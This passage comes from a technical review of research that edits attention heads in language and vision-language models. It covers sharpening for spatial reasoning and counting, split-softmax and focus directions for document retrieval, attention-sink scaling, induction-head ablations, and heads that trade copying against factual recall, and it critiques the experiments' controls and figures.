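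The language model can also compute the order itself. When Cui and colleagues removed the order from the encoder's output, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. In that case, the language model built its own record of the order in its middle layers, storing it on the objects' tokens rather than across strips. This record is secondary when the encoder's information is intact.

On COCO photographs, Cui and colleagues strengthened the encoder's signal by adding the classifier's directions to every image token. This corrected 40% of Gemma 3 4B's errors and 55% of Qwen2-VL 2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. They chose the strength of the edit for each question individually, which inflates all four figures, but the gains persisted when they chose it on separate validation data. The edit raised Qwen2-VL 2B's accuracy from 60% to 82%, a much larger gain than scaling attention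 gave the LLaVA models on COCO.

Cui and colleagues did not test LLaVA. If LLaVA's encoder also spreads position information over the background, flattening could help for a reason unrelated to finding the right object, because a flatter head averages over more image tokens, including background tokens that a sharp head ignores. Any attention edit would also have limited effect, because reweighting the image tokens cannot restore an arrangement that the encoder has represented badly.

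### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

A model can attend to the right region of an image and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. In models from several families, the deeper layers attended much more to the marked patches than to the rest of the image, even on questions the models got wrong. In one example, a model attended to the right words on a product label but answered with a phrase that often accompanies the brand's name.

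Such errors arise after the model has found the evidence. Sharpening might still help by giving the evidence more weight, but it can't correct a later step that discards it. In the main tests, models read text in documents, receipts and photographs, so the result may not apply to spatial relations. On Controlled A, correct and incorrect answers did differ clearly in where the model attended.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the models use what they attend to. They picked the layers whose attention best matched the marked regions, darkened the parts of the picture that got little attention in those layers, and ran the model again on the result. Exact-match accuracy rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points in eight models.

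This resembles sharpening because it makes the regions that already have the most attention stand out further. However, the darkened picture goes through the image encoder again, which changes the image tokens as well as the weights on them. For the LLaVA and InternVL models, the researchers took the attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL. The 11.1-point gain for a LLaVA model therefore shows that highlighting the right region helps, but it doesn't show that LLaVA had found the region by itself.

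### Sharpening only the heads that count

ScalingVis treats every head alike, whether or not it is relevant to the question. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that only a few heads in vision-language models specialise in spatial reasoning. Removing these heads lowers accuracy, and emphasising them raises it. This suggests finding the heads that do a task and editing only those. Che, Xue and colleagues tried this for counting in *Counting Circuits* (2026).

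Vision-language models are bad at counting, even in simple images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives the right number for only 76% of images with one to ten black dots on a white background. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) tested broader schemes for reweighting attention on Qwen 2.5, and nearly all of them left average accuracy close to the baseline, at about 19% to 20% on images with up to 50 objects.

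Che and colleagues first located where in the network the count passes from the image to the answer. They made pairs of images that differ only in the number of dots, such as three and five, and patched states between the two runs. Up to about layer 15 of 28, patching the image tokens changed the answer to the other image's count. After that, patching the image tokens had less effect and patching the last token of the prompt had more, with a peak at layer 23. Patching the words of the question had hardly any effect. Counting in this model therefore seems to use Salazar and colleagues' direct route, which makes the last token's attention to the image a more promising target here than for spatial relations.

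They then patched one head at a time, replacing its output on one image with its output on the other and measuring how far the model's preference moved from one number to the other. On 100 pairs of images, 43 of the 784 heads had an importance score above their threshold of 0.05.

To sort these heads by function, the researchers measured where each one attends and translated its output into words. Their translation method, HeadLens, takes what a single head writes into the residual stream, adjusts it with a learned transformation for that layer, and applies the model's own final step to see which words it favours. Two groups of heads matter most for counting:

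- **Routing heads** attend mostly to the image and carry information from it towards the answer. They are mainly in layers 18 to 24. Head 10 in layer 18 puts 94% of its attention on the image, but its top word is the right number only 3% of the time.
- **Aggregation heads** come later and collect the count from what earlier heads have written. The most important, head 26 in layer 26, puts only 3% of its attention on the image, but its top word is the right number 55% of the time.

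Other heads in the first layers respond to colour and shape, and two late heads respond to whether any object is present and how hard the counting is. The temperature edit changes only the routing and aggregation heads, not these.

For each selected head h, the edit multiplies all the logits by

c_h = α·γ_h

where α is a base factor for the whole model and γ_h reflects the head's importance. Unlike ScalingVis, it scales a head's text and image logits together, so it preserves the head's ranking of all tokens.

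However, the size of c_h is unclear. The twenty highest importance scores range from 0.80 to 0.05. Taken literally, the formula with α = 1.2 would give the most important head a factor of 0.96 and the twentieth a factor of 0.06, flattening attention in both. But Che and colleagues say that α = 1 leaves attention unchanged, which is true only if γ_h is 1. They probably rescaled the scores before using them.

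They tested the edit on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they had already fine-tuned on 8,000 simple counting images, with an added training objective that drew the model's attention to the objects. They used three general benchmarks: MMMU, which covers university subjects; RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday photographs; and MathVista, which combines mathematics with images.

| Model | MMMU | RealWorldQA | MathVista | Average |
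|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no scaling | 56.11 | 64.05 | 58.20 | 59.45 |
| α = 1.1 | 56.14 | 63.94 | 58.10 | 59.39 |
| α = 1.2 | 56.33 | 64.12 | 58.20 | 59.55 |
| α = 1.3 | 56.43 | 64.05 | 57.90 | 59.46 |
| α = 1.2, with larger outputs from the counting heads | 56.33 | 64.14 | 58.30 | 59.59 |

At the best setting, the average rises from 59.45 to 59.55. The three benchmarks together have about 2,700 questions, so this amounts to two or three more correct answers. At α = 1.3, the MathVista score falls by 0.3 points, or three questions in a thousand. A drop this small may not need an explanation, but Che and colleagues suggest that oversharpening may suppress other heads that mathematics needs. A simpler possibility is that mathematics uses some of the heads being sharpened. When Che and colleagues ranked heads by importance for several tasks, counting and the tasks that demand more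 reasoning shared at least a third of their combined top-20 list.

General benchmarks are also a weak test of a counting edit. The results are more encouraging on realistic generated images with up to ten objects, where the complete method scored 84.8%, compared with 82.3% for fine-tuning and the attention objective alone. But the test has only 180 images, so the difference is four or five images. The complete method also appears to include a second edit, because its general benchmark scores match the last row of the table, where the counting heads' outputs are also larger. That edit changes how much the heads contribute, not where they attend, so the 2.5-point gain can't be credited to sharpening.

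### Why the better-understood edit did less

One reason for the small effect is that fine-tuning had already adjusted the query and key weights in every layer. If sharper counting heads reduced the training error, fine-tuning could have already sharpened them. ScalingVis, in contrast, used models with no training on the task beyond what their developers gave them, and one of them got about half the questions wrong.

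Counting may also need a particular degree of sharpness. A head outputs an average, and the average of three identical dots is the same as the average of five. A head can still convey the number if it splits its attention between the dots and another token, because more dots then take a larger share. Suppose each dot has a logit of 1 and the other token has a logit of 3. Three dots together get 0.29 of the weight, and five get 0.40. At c = 1.2, five dots get only 0.31, which later layers would interpret as roughly three. Che and colleagues don't show that Qwen's heads count this way, but even mild sharpening corrupts the count in any head that does, unless later layers adapt.

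The two studies also chose their factors differently. Chen and colleagues tried factors from 0.5 to 2, chose the best for each test, and found that flattening rather than sharpening often helped on the staged photographs. Che and colleagues tried base factors only from 1.1 to 1.3 and used the same one for every test. Their patching results identify heads whose outputs affect the count, but an important head may already be sharp enough, or too sharp.

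Swapping the two designs would be more informative. Experimenters could apply Che and colleagues' edit, with factors both above and below 1, to the original Qwen2.5-VL and evaluate it on a large counting test. They could also apply Chen and colleagues' edit while holding the image's total share of attention constant, first in all heads and then only in those that patching identifies as important for spatial relations. If LLaVA-1.6 still reached 97% on Controlled A, the gain would come from how attention is distributed within the image, and the experimenters would also know in which heads.

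## Heads that attend to the relevant document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, changed 20 of the 672 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and raised its accuracy on a question-answering test from 59% to 91.6%. Unlike sharpening, this edit moves attention to a passage that the experimenter has marked. They also tested an edit that needs no marking, which raised accuracy much less.

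### Finding the heads

Each prompt contains 20 documents and a question that someone typed into Google. One document contains the answer, and the other 19 are distractors retrieved by a search system. The relevant document is in position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. An answer counts as correct if it matches one on a list of accepted answers.

The researchers score a head by adding up its attention weights on the relevant document for each token of the model's answer. They average these sums over the answer's tokens, then over all the questions. Ye and colleagues chose heads for DySCO in a similar way, but measured attention from the question's tokens instead of the answer's.

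A head that divided all its attention equally among the documents would score 0.05. Only 113 of the 672 heads score higher than that, 37 score above 0.1 and two score above 0.2. Zhu and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads. Most of the heads that score above 0.1 are in layers 8 to 18 of the model's 28. Only five of the top 20 are also among the top 20 retrieval heads, which have to copy tokens as well as attend to the right passage.

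The table shows the average attention of the highest-scoring head, head 23 in layer 13. The first two rows cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given just the relevant document.

| Prompt and answer | Relevant document | Most-attended distractor | Attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 documents, right answer | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 20 documents, wrong answer | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
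| Relevant document only | 0.56 | – | 0.19 |

When the model answers wrongly, this head gives one distractor about twice as much attention as the relevant document. Sharpening would tend to make such errors worse. But these measurements don't show that the head causes the errors, because the researchers took them while the model was writing, and a model copying a wrong answer from a distractor will attend to that distractor.

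### Moving attention to a marked document

To test for a causal effect, Zhu and colleagues used split-softmax, an edit from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). That paper applied it to every head to keep chatbots following their opening instructions, which get a smaller share of attention with each turn. Stronger edits kept the chatbot closer to its instructions but lowered its score on MMLU.

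Let s be the share of a head's attention that goes to the marked passage. Split-softmax changes this share to

s^τ

The intervention raises the passage's share of the attention to the power τ. It multiplies all the weights inside the passage by one number and all the weights outside by another, so that they still sum to 1. The share increases when τ is below 1 and decreases when τ is above 1. For example, a share of 0.2 becomes 0.38 at τ = 0.6, 0.62 at τ = 0.3 and 0.85 at τ = 0.1. It falls to 0.09 at τ = 1.5 and is practically zero at τ = 1,000.

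Like Venkateswaran and Contractor's method, this edit is equivalent to adding a bias to the logits of the marked tokens, and the bias changes with every query. At τ = 0.1, the bias is 3.1 for a head that gives the passage 0.2 of its attention and 5.1 for a head that gives it 0.01. The edit therefore changes the logits most in heads that hardly attend to the passage. It raises the second head's share of attention on the passage from 0.01 to 0.63.

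| Prompt | Edit to the top 20 contextual heads | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 19 distractors, no relevant document | None | 27.6% |
| All 20 documents | Less attention to the relevant document | 32.0% |
| All 20 documents | None | 59% |
| Relevant document only | None | 84.7% |
| All 20 documents | More attention to the relevant document (τ = 0.1) | 91.6% |

Lowering attention to the relevant document in 3% of the heads left the model doing little better than if the document had been absent. The other 652 heads could still attend to the document but did not make up for the loss. Part of the drop may come from increased attention to the distractors, because the weight removed from the relevant document goes to all the other tokens in proportion to the weight they already have.

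With attention raised, the model did better than when it had only the relevant document, so the edit does more than cancel the distraction. The head in the first table gives the document 0.56 of its attention when there are no distractors, whereas τ = 0.1 would raise a share of 0.21 to about 0.86. Even without distractors, these heads apparently attend to the document less than is best for this task.

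Accuracy improved at all three exponents below 1 and fell at those above 1. For each exponent below 1, it rose as the researchers edited more of the top heads, up to 20, and then declined. At τ = 0.1 with 600 heads edited, it fell below the 59% measured without editing. This decline would be expected if most heads serve other functions, because the edit raises the document's share of a head's attention to well over half even when that share started at 1%.

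Zhu and colleagues also edited randomly chosen heads at τ = 0.3. With fewer than 20 random heads, accuracy rose by less than 0.3 points, and with 50 it fell. This is a fairly strong control because the edit changes attention a lot even in heads that normally ignore the document. Above 400 heads, random and top-ranked choices did about equally well, but 400 random heads would include about 12 of the top 20. Choosing the random heads from layers 8 to 18 would have been a stricter control, since an edit may matter more in the middle of the network.

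The researchers conclude that contextual heads "control the overall attention" of the model. However, they measured accuracy, not what the other heads attended to after the edit. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that these heads carry the answer from the document to the text being written.

### How much the marking contributes

Raising and lowering attention had opposite effects, and random heads did not reproduce the gain. This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on where these heads attend. The 91.6% is weaker evidence about what goes wrong in the unedited model, because picking one document out of 20 is a large part of the task, and the experimenter did that part by marking the relevant document. Marking a distractor instead would be a useful test, since the model should then answer from the distractor if these heads control which document it uses.

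In prompt highlighting, a user marks the text that matters. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens certain directions in the keys of marked tokens, in heads that respond to relevance. In one test, the prompt states an old fact and then a new one that contradicts it. The new fact is marked, and the model should use it. Qwen3-4B scored 45.0% unedited and 57.7% with asterisks around the marked text. With the edit, it scored 99.0% using directions learned from examples and 95.0% using random directions, which gives some idea of how much marking contributes.

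Random directions can work because strengthening a random part of a key multiplies the token's logit, on average, by slightly more than 1. This raises the token's weight when the logit is positive. Most of Qwen's gain therefore came from marking the right text and editing suitable heads. The directions mattered more in Gemma 3 12B, where random ones gave 63.1% and learned ones gave 98.9%.

The choice of heads mattered most when the model had to rewrite a text without gendered pronouns. The unedited Qwen3-4B scored 90.5%. The score fell to 88.7% when Li and colleagues edited only the selected heads using random directions, and to 37.0% when they edited every head this way.

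Marking helps less when it is less specific. In *PRISM-Δ*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer, and marked passages 4 to 25. Their method, which also edits keys, raised Qwen3-8B's score, averaged over seven positions of the answer, from 46.7% to 52.7%. When Li and colleagues marked all the passages, results for answers in the middle sometimes got worse.

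Even an exact mark helps only if attention is limiting the model's performance. *QRAE* (2026) studies agents that search for information over many steps. Adding a bias of 6 to the passage with the evidence, in selected heads, raised their success rate from 11% to 19%. A bias of 6 multiplies a token's weight by about 400 before normalisation; a bias of 2 had no effect. Applying the bias only while the model read its prompt worked as well as keeping it on while the model wrote. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, edited attention from the answer tokens.

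### Focus directions

In normal use nobody marks the relevant document, so Zhu and colleagues looked for an edit that works without a mark. For each head they learned two vectors, called focus directions, one to add to every query and the other to every key. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the vectors to maximise the head's attention to the relevant document, using prompts with only that document, followed by the model's own answer.

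At test time, with all 20 documents in the prompt, the researchers multiplied both vectors by a strength α and added them in the top heads. At α = 0.3 in 20 heads, accuracy rose from the unedited model's 59.4% to 67.1%. It was 65.1% at α = 0.5 and 45.8% at α = 1. A negative α also lowered accuracy. Editing more than 20 heads always gave lower accuracy than editing 20.

The gain is about a quarter of what split-softmax achieved. Zhu and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly because some distractors contain a reasonable answer that is not on the list. A model gets no credit for finding such an answer by itself, whereas a mark directs it to the listed one.

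Most of the extra attention came from the attention sink. In head 2 of layer 14, α = 0.2 lowered the sink's share from 0.29 to 0.10, while the relevant document's share rose from 0.19 to 0.32 and the distractors' combined share rose from 0.34 to 0.42. The training prompts help explain this because they contained no distractors. The vectors could therefore only take attention from the sink and other text outside the document, and training never penalised attention to a wrong document.

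Besides moving weight off the sink, the vectors raised the relevant document's weight relative to the distractors. If the weight that left the sink had gone to all the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, the relevant document's share would have risen only to about 0.24.

### Adding a vector and multiplying by a constant

Adding focus directions d_Q and d_K does not simply scale the logits. Leaving out the division by √d, the new logit of token j is

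(q + αd_Q)·(kⱼ + αd_K) = q·kⱼ + α(d_Q·kⱼ) + α(q·d_K) + α²(d_Q·d_K)

The last two terms are the same for every token, so the softmax cancels them. With rotary encoding, this holds only if the vectors are added after the rotation. This leaves the original logit plus α(d_Q·kⱼ), a bias that depends on the token's key but not on the query.

Suppose each document is one token, and the sink has a logit of 3, a distractor 2 and the relevant document 1.5. Suppose also that the added vector lowers the sink's logit by 2, leaves the distractor's unchanged and raises the relevant document's by 1.

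| Edit | Sink | Distractor | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Double all logits | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Add the vector | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Adding the vector reverses the order, which no positive scale factor can do. However, the example simply assumes that the vector favours the relevant document. In these prompts the documents come before the question, and a token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens, so the documents' keys carry no information about the question. Only q·kⱼ can reflect which document answers it. The added term can favour document tokens over the sink, or perhaps names and dates over punctuation, but it can't favour one document over another based on the question.

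This may be why strong focus directions fail. As α grows, the fixed preference outweighs the match between query and key, and the head attends to the same kinds of token regardless of the question. At α = 1, the sink received less than 0.0001 of the top head's attention, but the most-attended distractor received as much as the relevant document, 0.35 each.

Ge and colleagues point out that multiplying part of a key avoids this limitation, because the boost then also depends on the query. Vectors added to a model for other purposes can also disturb attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that ordinary vectors for steering a model's behaviour made the model much worse at finding facts in texts longer than 4,000 tokens.

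### Is the sink's attention wasted?

Zhu and colleagues moved attention from the sink to the text in three instruction-tuned models and the base versions of two of them, and tested them on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. The results were mixed, which suggests that attention on the sink is not simply unused. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B's score on one retrieval task rose from 48% to 63%, but Llama 3.2 3B's average over all tasks fell from 48.8 to 47.9 with 20 heads edited and to 47.6 with 10.

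They report that some focus direction, positive or negative, improved performance in 34 of 48 cases. But they tried four settings in each case, and the best of four will often beat the unedited model by chance.

They also suggest that focus directions help when the sink gets an unusually large share of attention, but the results on TREC Coarse, where the model classifies questions by type, only partly support this. With 8,000-token prompts, the sink got 45% of the attention in Llama's contextual heads, compared with an average of 27% across all tasks, and focus directions raised accuracy from 69% to 75%. With 16,000-token prompts, the sink got 54%, but focus directions lowered accuracy from 83% to 79%. A large sink share is therefore not a reliable sign that the model attends too little to the text.

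### Scaling attention to the first token alone

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroTuning*, tested the sink more directly by changing only the attention to the first token. Their method multiplies that token's weight by γ and renormalises. If the original weight is a₀, every other token's weight is divided by

D = 1 + (γ − 1)a₀

A head might give the first token a weight of 0.80 and two other tokens weights of 0.15 and 0.05. At γ = 0.5 these become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, and at γ = 2 they become 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03. Han and colleagues call the first change sharpening because it widens the gap between the other two tokens' weights, and the second flattening because it narrows that gap. But the ratio between those two weights stays at three to one, so the head is no more selective between the two tokens than before.

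The sink's value vector is usually small, so dividing the other weights by D divides nearly the whole output of the head by D. In the example, γ = 0.5 multiplies the content's contribution by 1.67, and γ = 2 multiplies it by 0.56.

When fast attention code doesn't expose the attention weights, the method scales the first token's key instead. This changes attention much more abruptly. If the first token's logit is 3, doubling its key multiplies its unnormalised weight by about 20, rather than 2. If the logit is negative, doubling the key shrinks the weight. Han and colleagues found similar trends with both methods at moderate scaling factors, but accuracy collapsed sooner when they scaled the key.

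Whether a model does better with more or less attention on the first token, the attention sink, depends on the task. Llama 3.1 8B did better with more when judging whether film reviews were positive, and with less when answering yes-or-no questions about a text or solving logic problems.

When Han and colleagues raised the first token's weight one head at a time, accuracy rose for some heads and fell for others. Their plots show 32 heads, the number in one layer of this model, so they may have edited the same-numbered head in every layer at once. The full method edits only heads from the larger of the two groups.

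| Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy | Seven classification tasks | Seven multiple-choice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| One factor for all heads | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| Selected heads only | 71.4% | 61.5% |

The method uses 500 labelled examples to choose the heads and the scaling factor for each task. On the yes-or-no questions, this raised accuracy from 69.6% to 82.4%, while a short fine-tuning run on the same examples reached 81.2%. The method can also choose them without labels, by picking the settings that make the model's predictions most confident on average. Accuracy over five tasks was 67.0% without labels, 67.5% with labels and 59.0% for the unedited model.

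Some of the gain comes from the model following the answer format more often. On the film reviews, the unedited model sometimes answered "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" were allowed, and the edit reduced such errors. The largest gain, from 44.6% to 66.6%, was on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where the unedited model did worse than guessing. The edit mostly corrected low-confidence answers. On the film reviews, it fixed over 80% of the errors made with confidence below 0.5, but almost none of those made with very high confidence.

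Scaling factors that left almost no attention on the first token tended to make the model repeat a single answer, and factors that put far too much attention there made it stop following complex instructions.

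## Heads that copy from the context

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" comes up again, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. Researchers understand these heads unusually well, at least in small models, and have edited their attention in several ways. Other heads make copying less likely, and researchers have attributed different jobs to them depending on the prompts used to test them.

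### How an induction head works

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raise the model's score for that token as its next prediction. Using random tokens rules out heads that simply favour plausible continuations.

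The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. At "Curie", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, "Marie", and writes into Curie's residual stream that "Marie" came before it.
2. The induction head computes its key for "Curie" from that stream, so the key now carries the information "preceded by Marie".
3. When "Marie" occurs again, the induction head's query there matches keys with that information, and the head attends to "Curie".
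4. The value and output matrices then pass on the identity of "Curie" and raise its score as the next token.

A head can't do this alone. Its attention logit depends only on the vectors of two tokens, and before any other head has acted, the vector for "Curie" contains nothing about the word before it. One-layer models therefore have no induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues blended each token's key with the previous token's key, one-layer models also became much better at using earlier text. GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the mechanism, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Marie" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

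Scaling an induction head's logits has a limited effect on what it copies. Suppose "Curie" has followed "Marie" twice and "Antoinette" has followed it once, and all three occurrences match equally well. "Curie" then gets twice as much of the head's attention as "Antoinette" at every scale factor. Sharpening mainly takes attention away from tokens that match less well.

### What ablations showed

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. They then removed heads one at a time from small models, using two kinds of ablation. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets every later computation change. A pattern-preserving ablation first runs the model to record all the attention weights, then runs it again with the head's output set to zero and every head forced to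 use the recorded weights. In this second kind, removing a head can change what later heads pass on, but not where they attend.

With the pattern-preserving method, almost all the benefit from context in small models without feedforward layers came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the measured benefit. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the damaged models became worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens where copying could improve the prediction. They consider the evidence only suggestive in small models with feedforward layers, and they did no ablations on their large models.

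The pattern-preserving method can miss heads that matter because they change where other heads attend. The earlier head in the mechanism above changes the induction head's keys, and so its attention. Because the method fixes the attention weights, removing the earlier head doesn't change how much the induction head attends to "Curie". The earlier head could therefore look unimportant even though induction depends on it.

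Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution this preserved. The contribution was measured as the damage done by removing the head. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the earlier head's contribution. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches preserved about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row preserved another 10%. The remaining quarter or so depended on attention that these rules don't describe.

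### Blocking only the induction pattern

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied larger models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They scored each head by its attention to the right tokens in repeated random sequences, and selected the top 1% or 3%. In Llama 3 8B, 3% is about 31 of 1,024 heads.

The main tasks use labels unrelated to the content, so the model has to learn them from examples in the prompt. In one task, "Foo" marks sequences such as "X H X H" and "Bar" marks random sequences. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

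Crosbie and Shutova compared two edits. The first replaced each selected head's output with its average over other texts. The second, called attention knockout, left the head in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. For example, the colon before the missing label could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. In the word-pair task, a fruit also could not attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers.

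| Accuracy with ten examples, 3% of heads edited | Unedited | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2 20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

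In Llama, blocking the pattern caused most of the accuracy loss that removing the heads caused, and in InternLM2 it caused more. This is good evidence that the heads contribute through this pattern and not through something else they do. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing just 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 59.7%, and that blocking the pattern in 1% of the heads lowered it to 65.3%.

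Blocking a head's usual attention pattern can do more harm than removing the head entirely. The knockout sets the blocked tokens' logits to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. If a head had 0.7 of its attention on the blocked tokens, the other weights grow by a factor of 3.3. When most of the remaining weight is on the attention sink, the head adds little. Otherwise it adds a strong signal from tokens it would normally almost ignore, which could explain the InternLM2 results.

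The knockout also removes more than the matching step, because it hides all the earlier labels from the final colon, whether or not they belong to similar examples. It would disrupt any head that carried label information to the answer, even one that didn't distinguish similar examples from the rest. Blocking only the labels of the similar examples would test the matching step separately.

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova only removed heads. They measured how much accuracy improved when the prompt contained ten examples instead of none. When Llama 3 8B had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of the heads reduced this improvement by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. They note that such experiments show that induction heads matter but cannot rule out that other mechanisms matter too.

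In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) removed up to ten induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B on similar tasks. Removing one head made little difference, but removing three or more lowered the model's accuracy at labelling patterned letter sequences by about 75 percentage points. This drop is much larger than the one Crosbie and Shutova found, but the two studies score answers differently. Crosbie and Shutova compare only the probabilities of the allowed labels, so a model that has lost the pattern still gets about half the answers right. Doan and colleagues score the token the model actually produces, and the damaged model sometimes produced broken text. They also set the heads' attention weights to zero, which removes the heads' output entirely instead of replacing it with an average.

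### A remembered fact against a false statement

Copying can conflict with what a model learned in training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this conflict with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the prompt gives "Google", while recalling the fact from training gives "Apple". GPT-2 small chose the copied word in 96% of prompts, and the larger Pythia 6.9B chose the fact in 30%.

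The researchers converted each head's output directly into scores for the two words. In GPT-2, several heads in the later layers favoured the copied word, "Google". Two others, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, provided about 70% of the total push toward the factual word, "Apple". All these heads attended mainly to the false attribute, "Google", but L10H7 and L11H10 lowered its score rather than raising that of "Apple". Removing both reduced factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

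Ortu and colleagues then strengthened these two heads by multiplying each head's attention weight from the last token to the false attribute. They tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 worked best, raising the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. The same edit to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

### Why this edit is not sharpening

The multiplication takes place after the softmax, and the other weights stay the same. If the attribute's original weight is p and its value vector is v, multiplying p by α gives

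new output = old output + (α − 1)·p·v

The weights now sum to 1 + (α − 1)·p instead of 1. The head's output shifts towards the attribute, as it would under sharpening, but it also grows.

Suppose a head gives the attribute a weight of 0.6 and the first token 0.4. Suppose also that full attention to the attribute would lower the copied word's score by 1, and that attention to the first token would not change it.

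| Edit | Attribute's weight | First token's weight | Sum | Change in the copied word's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Double all logits | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Multiply the attribute's weight by 5, then renormalise | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Multiply the attribute's weight by 5 only | 3.00 | 0.40 | 3.40 | −3.00 |

Attention weights that sum to 1 can lower the score by at most 1, so the last edit has three times the effect of the sharpest possible attention. When most of the other weight is on a sink with a small value vector, the edit is nearly the same as multiplying the head's whole output by 5, which makes the output larger but hardly changes its direction.

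Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with a range of factors in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, and their results roughly show how much this matters. GPT-2 gave the fact in 4% of prompts without the edit, 14% at a factor of 2, 50% at 5 and 53% at 10. If both heads already give the attribute half their attention, sharpening can at most double the attribute's contribution. Sharpening would then achieve about as much as a factor of 2, and most of the rise to 50% would come from the larger output.

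At a factor of 100, GPT-2 gave the fact in only 70 of the 10,000 prompts and mostly produced unrelated words. This is expected from an edit that can make the output arbitrarily large. A renormalised version could not raise the attribute's weight above 1.

Setting the same weight to zero reduced factual answers to 0.65%, exactly the figure that Ortu and colleagues report for removing both heads. Unless their ablation was this same edit, nearly all of the two heads' effect on these prompts depends on that one weight.

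### What changed with the wording

The second re-examination is *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025). Both re-examinations come from the University of Amsterdam, and they share an author. Both reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They found a few specialised heads in the later layers, and strengthening the right ones caused a large shift towards the fact. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by factors of up to 10, the model mostly went on copying.

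Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model gets right without the false statement. But Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2's top prediction was the fact for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia's for 9,137. They filtered the prompts again, then replaced "Redefine" with other words. They also replaced the second sentence with a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:".

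The table gives shares of all prompts, worked out from their counts for GPT-2 with a factor of 5.

| Prompt | Fact, before → after | Copied word, before → after | Neither, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5% → 45% | 95% → 52% | 3% |
| "Validate" | 6% → 47% | 93% → 47% | 6% |
| "Review" | 2% → 30% | 98% → 67% | 3% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 50% → 64% | 50% → 4% | 32% |

A single opening word changed the result of the edit by up to 17 points. The question had a larger effect. When given the question, the unedited model gave about as many factual answers as the model with the attention edit gave on the original prompts. The original prompts therefore measured, in large part, GPT-2's tendency to finish a repeated sentence in the same way.

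Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% factual answers for the edited model on questions, but that figure excludes answers that were neither the copied word nor the factual one. The edit nearly eliminated copying, but in most of those cases the model did not produce the fact instead. Copied answers fell by 1,996, while factual answers rose by only 593.

Campregher and colleagues varied whether the false statement and the sentence after it had the same form. When the forms matched, unedited GPT-2 gave the fact in at most 4% of prompts. When the false statement was "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the second sentence kept its usual form, unedited GPT-2 gave the fact in 22% of prompts, and a factor of 5 raised this to 77%. An induction head has less to match when the two sentences differ, so there is less copying to overcome.

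### Facts that were already in the prompt

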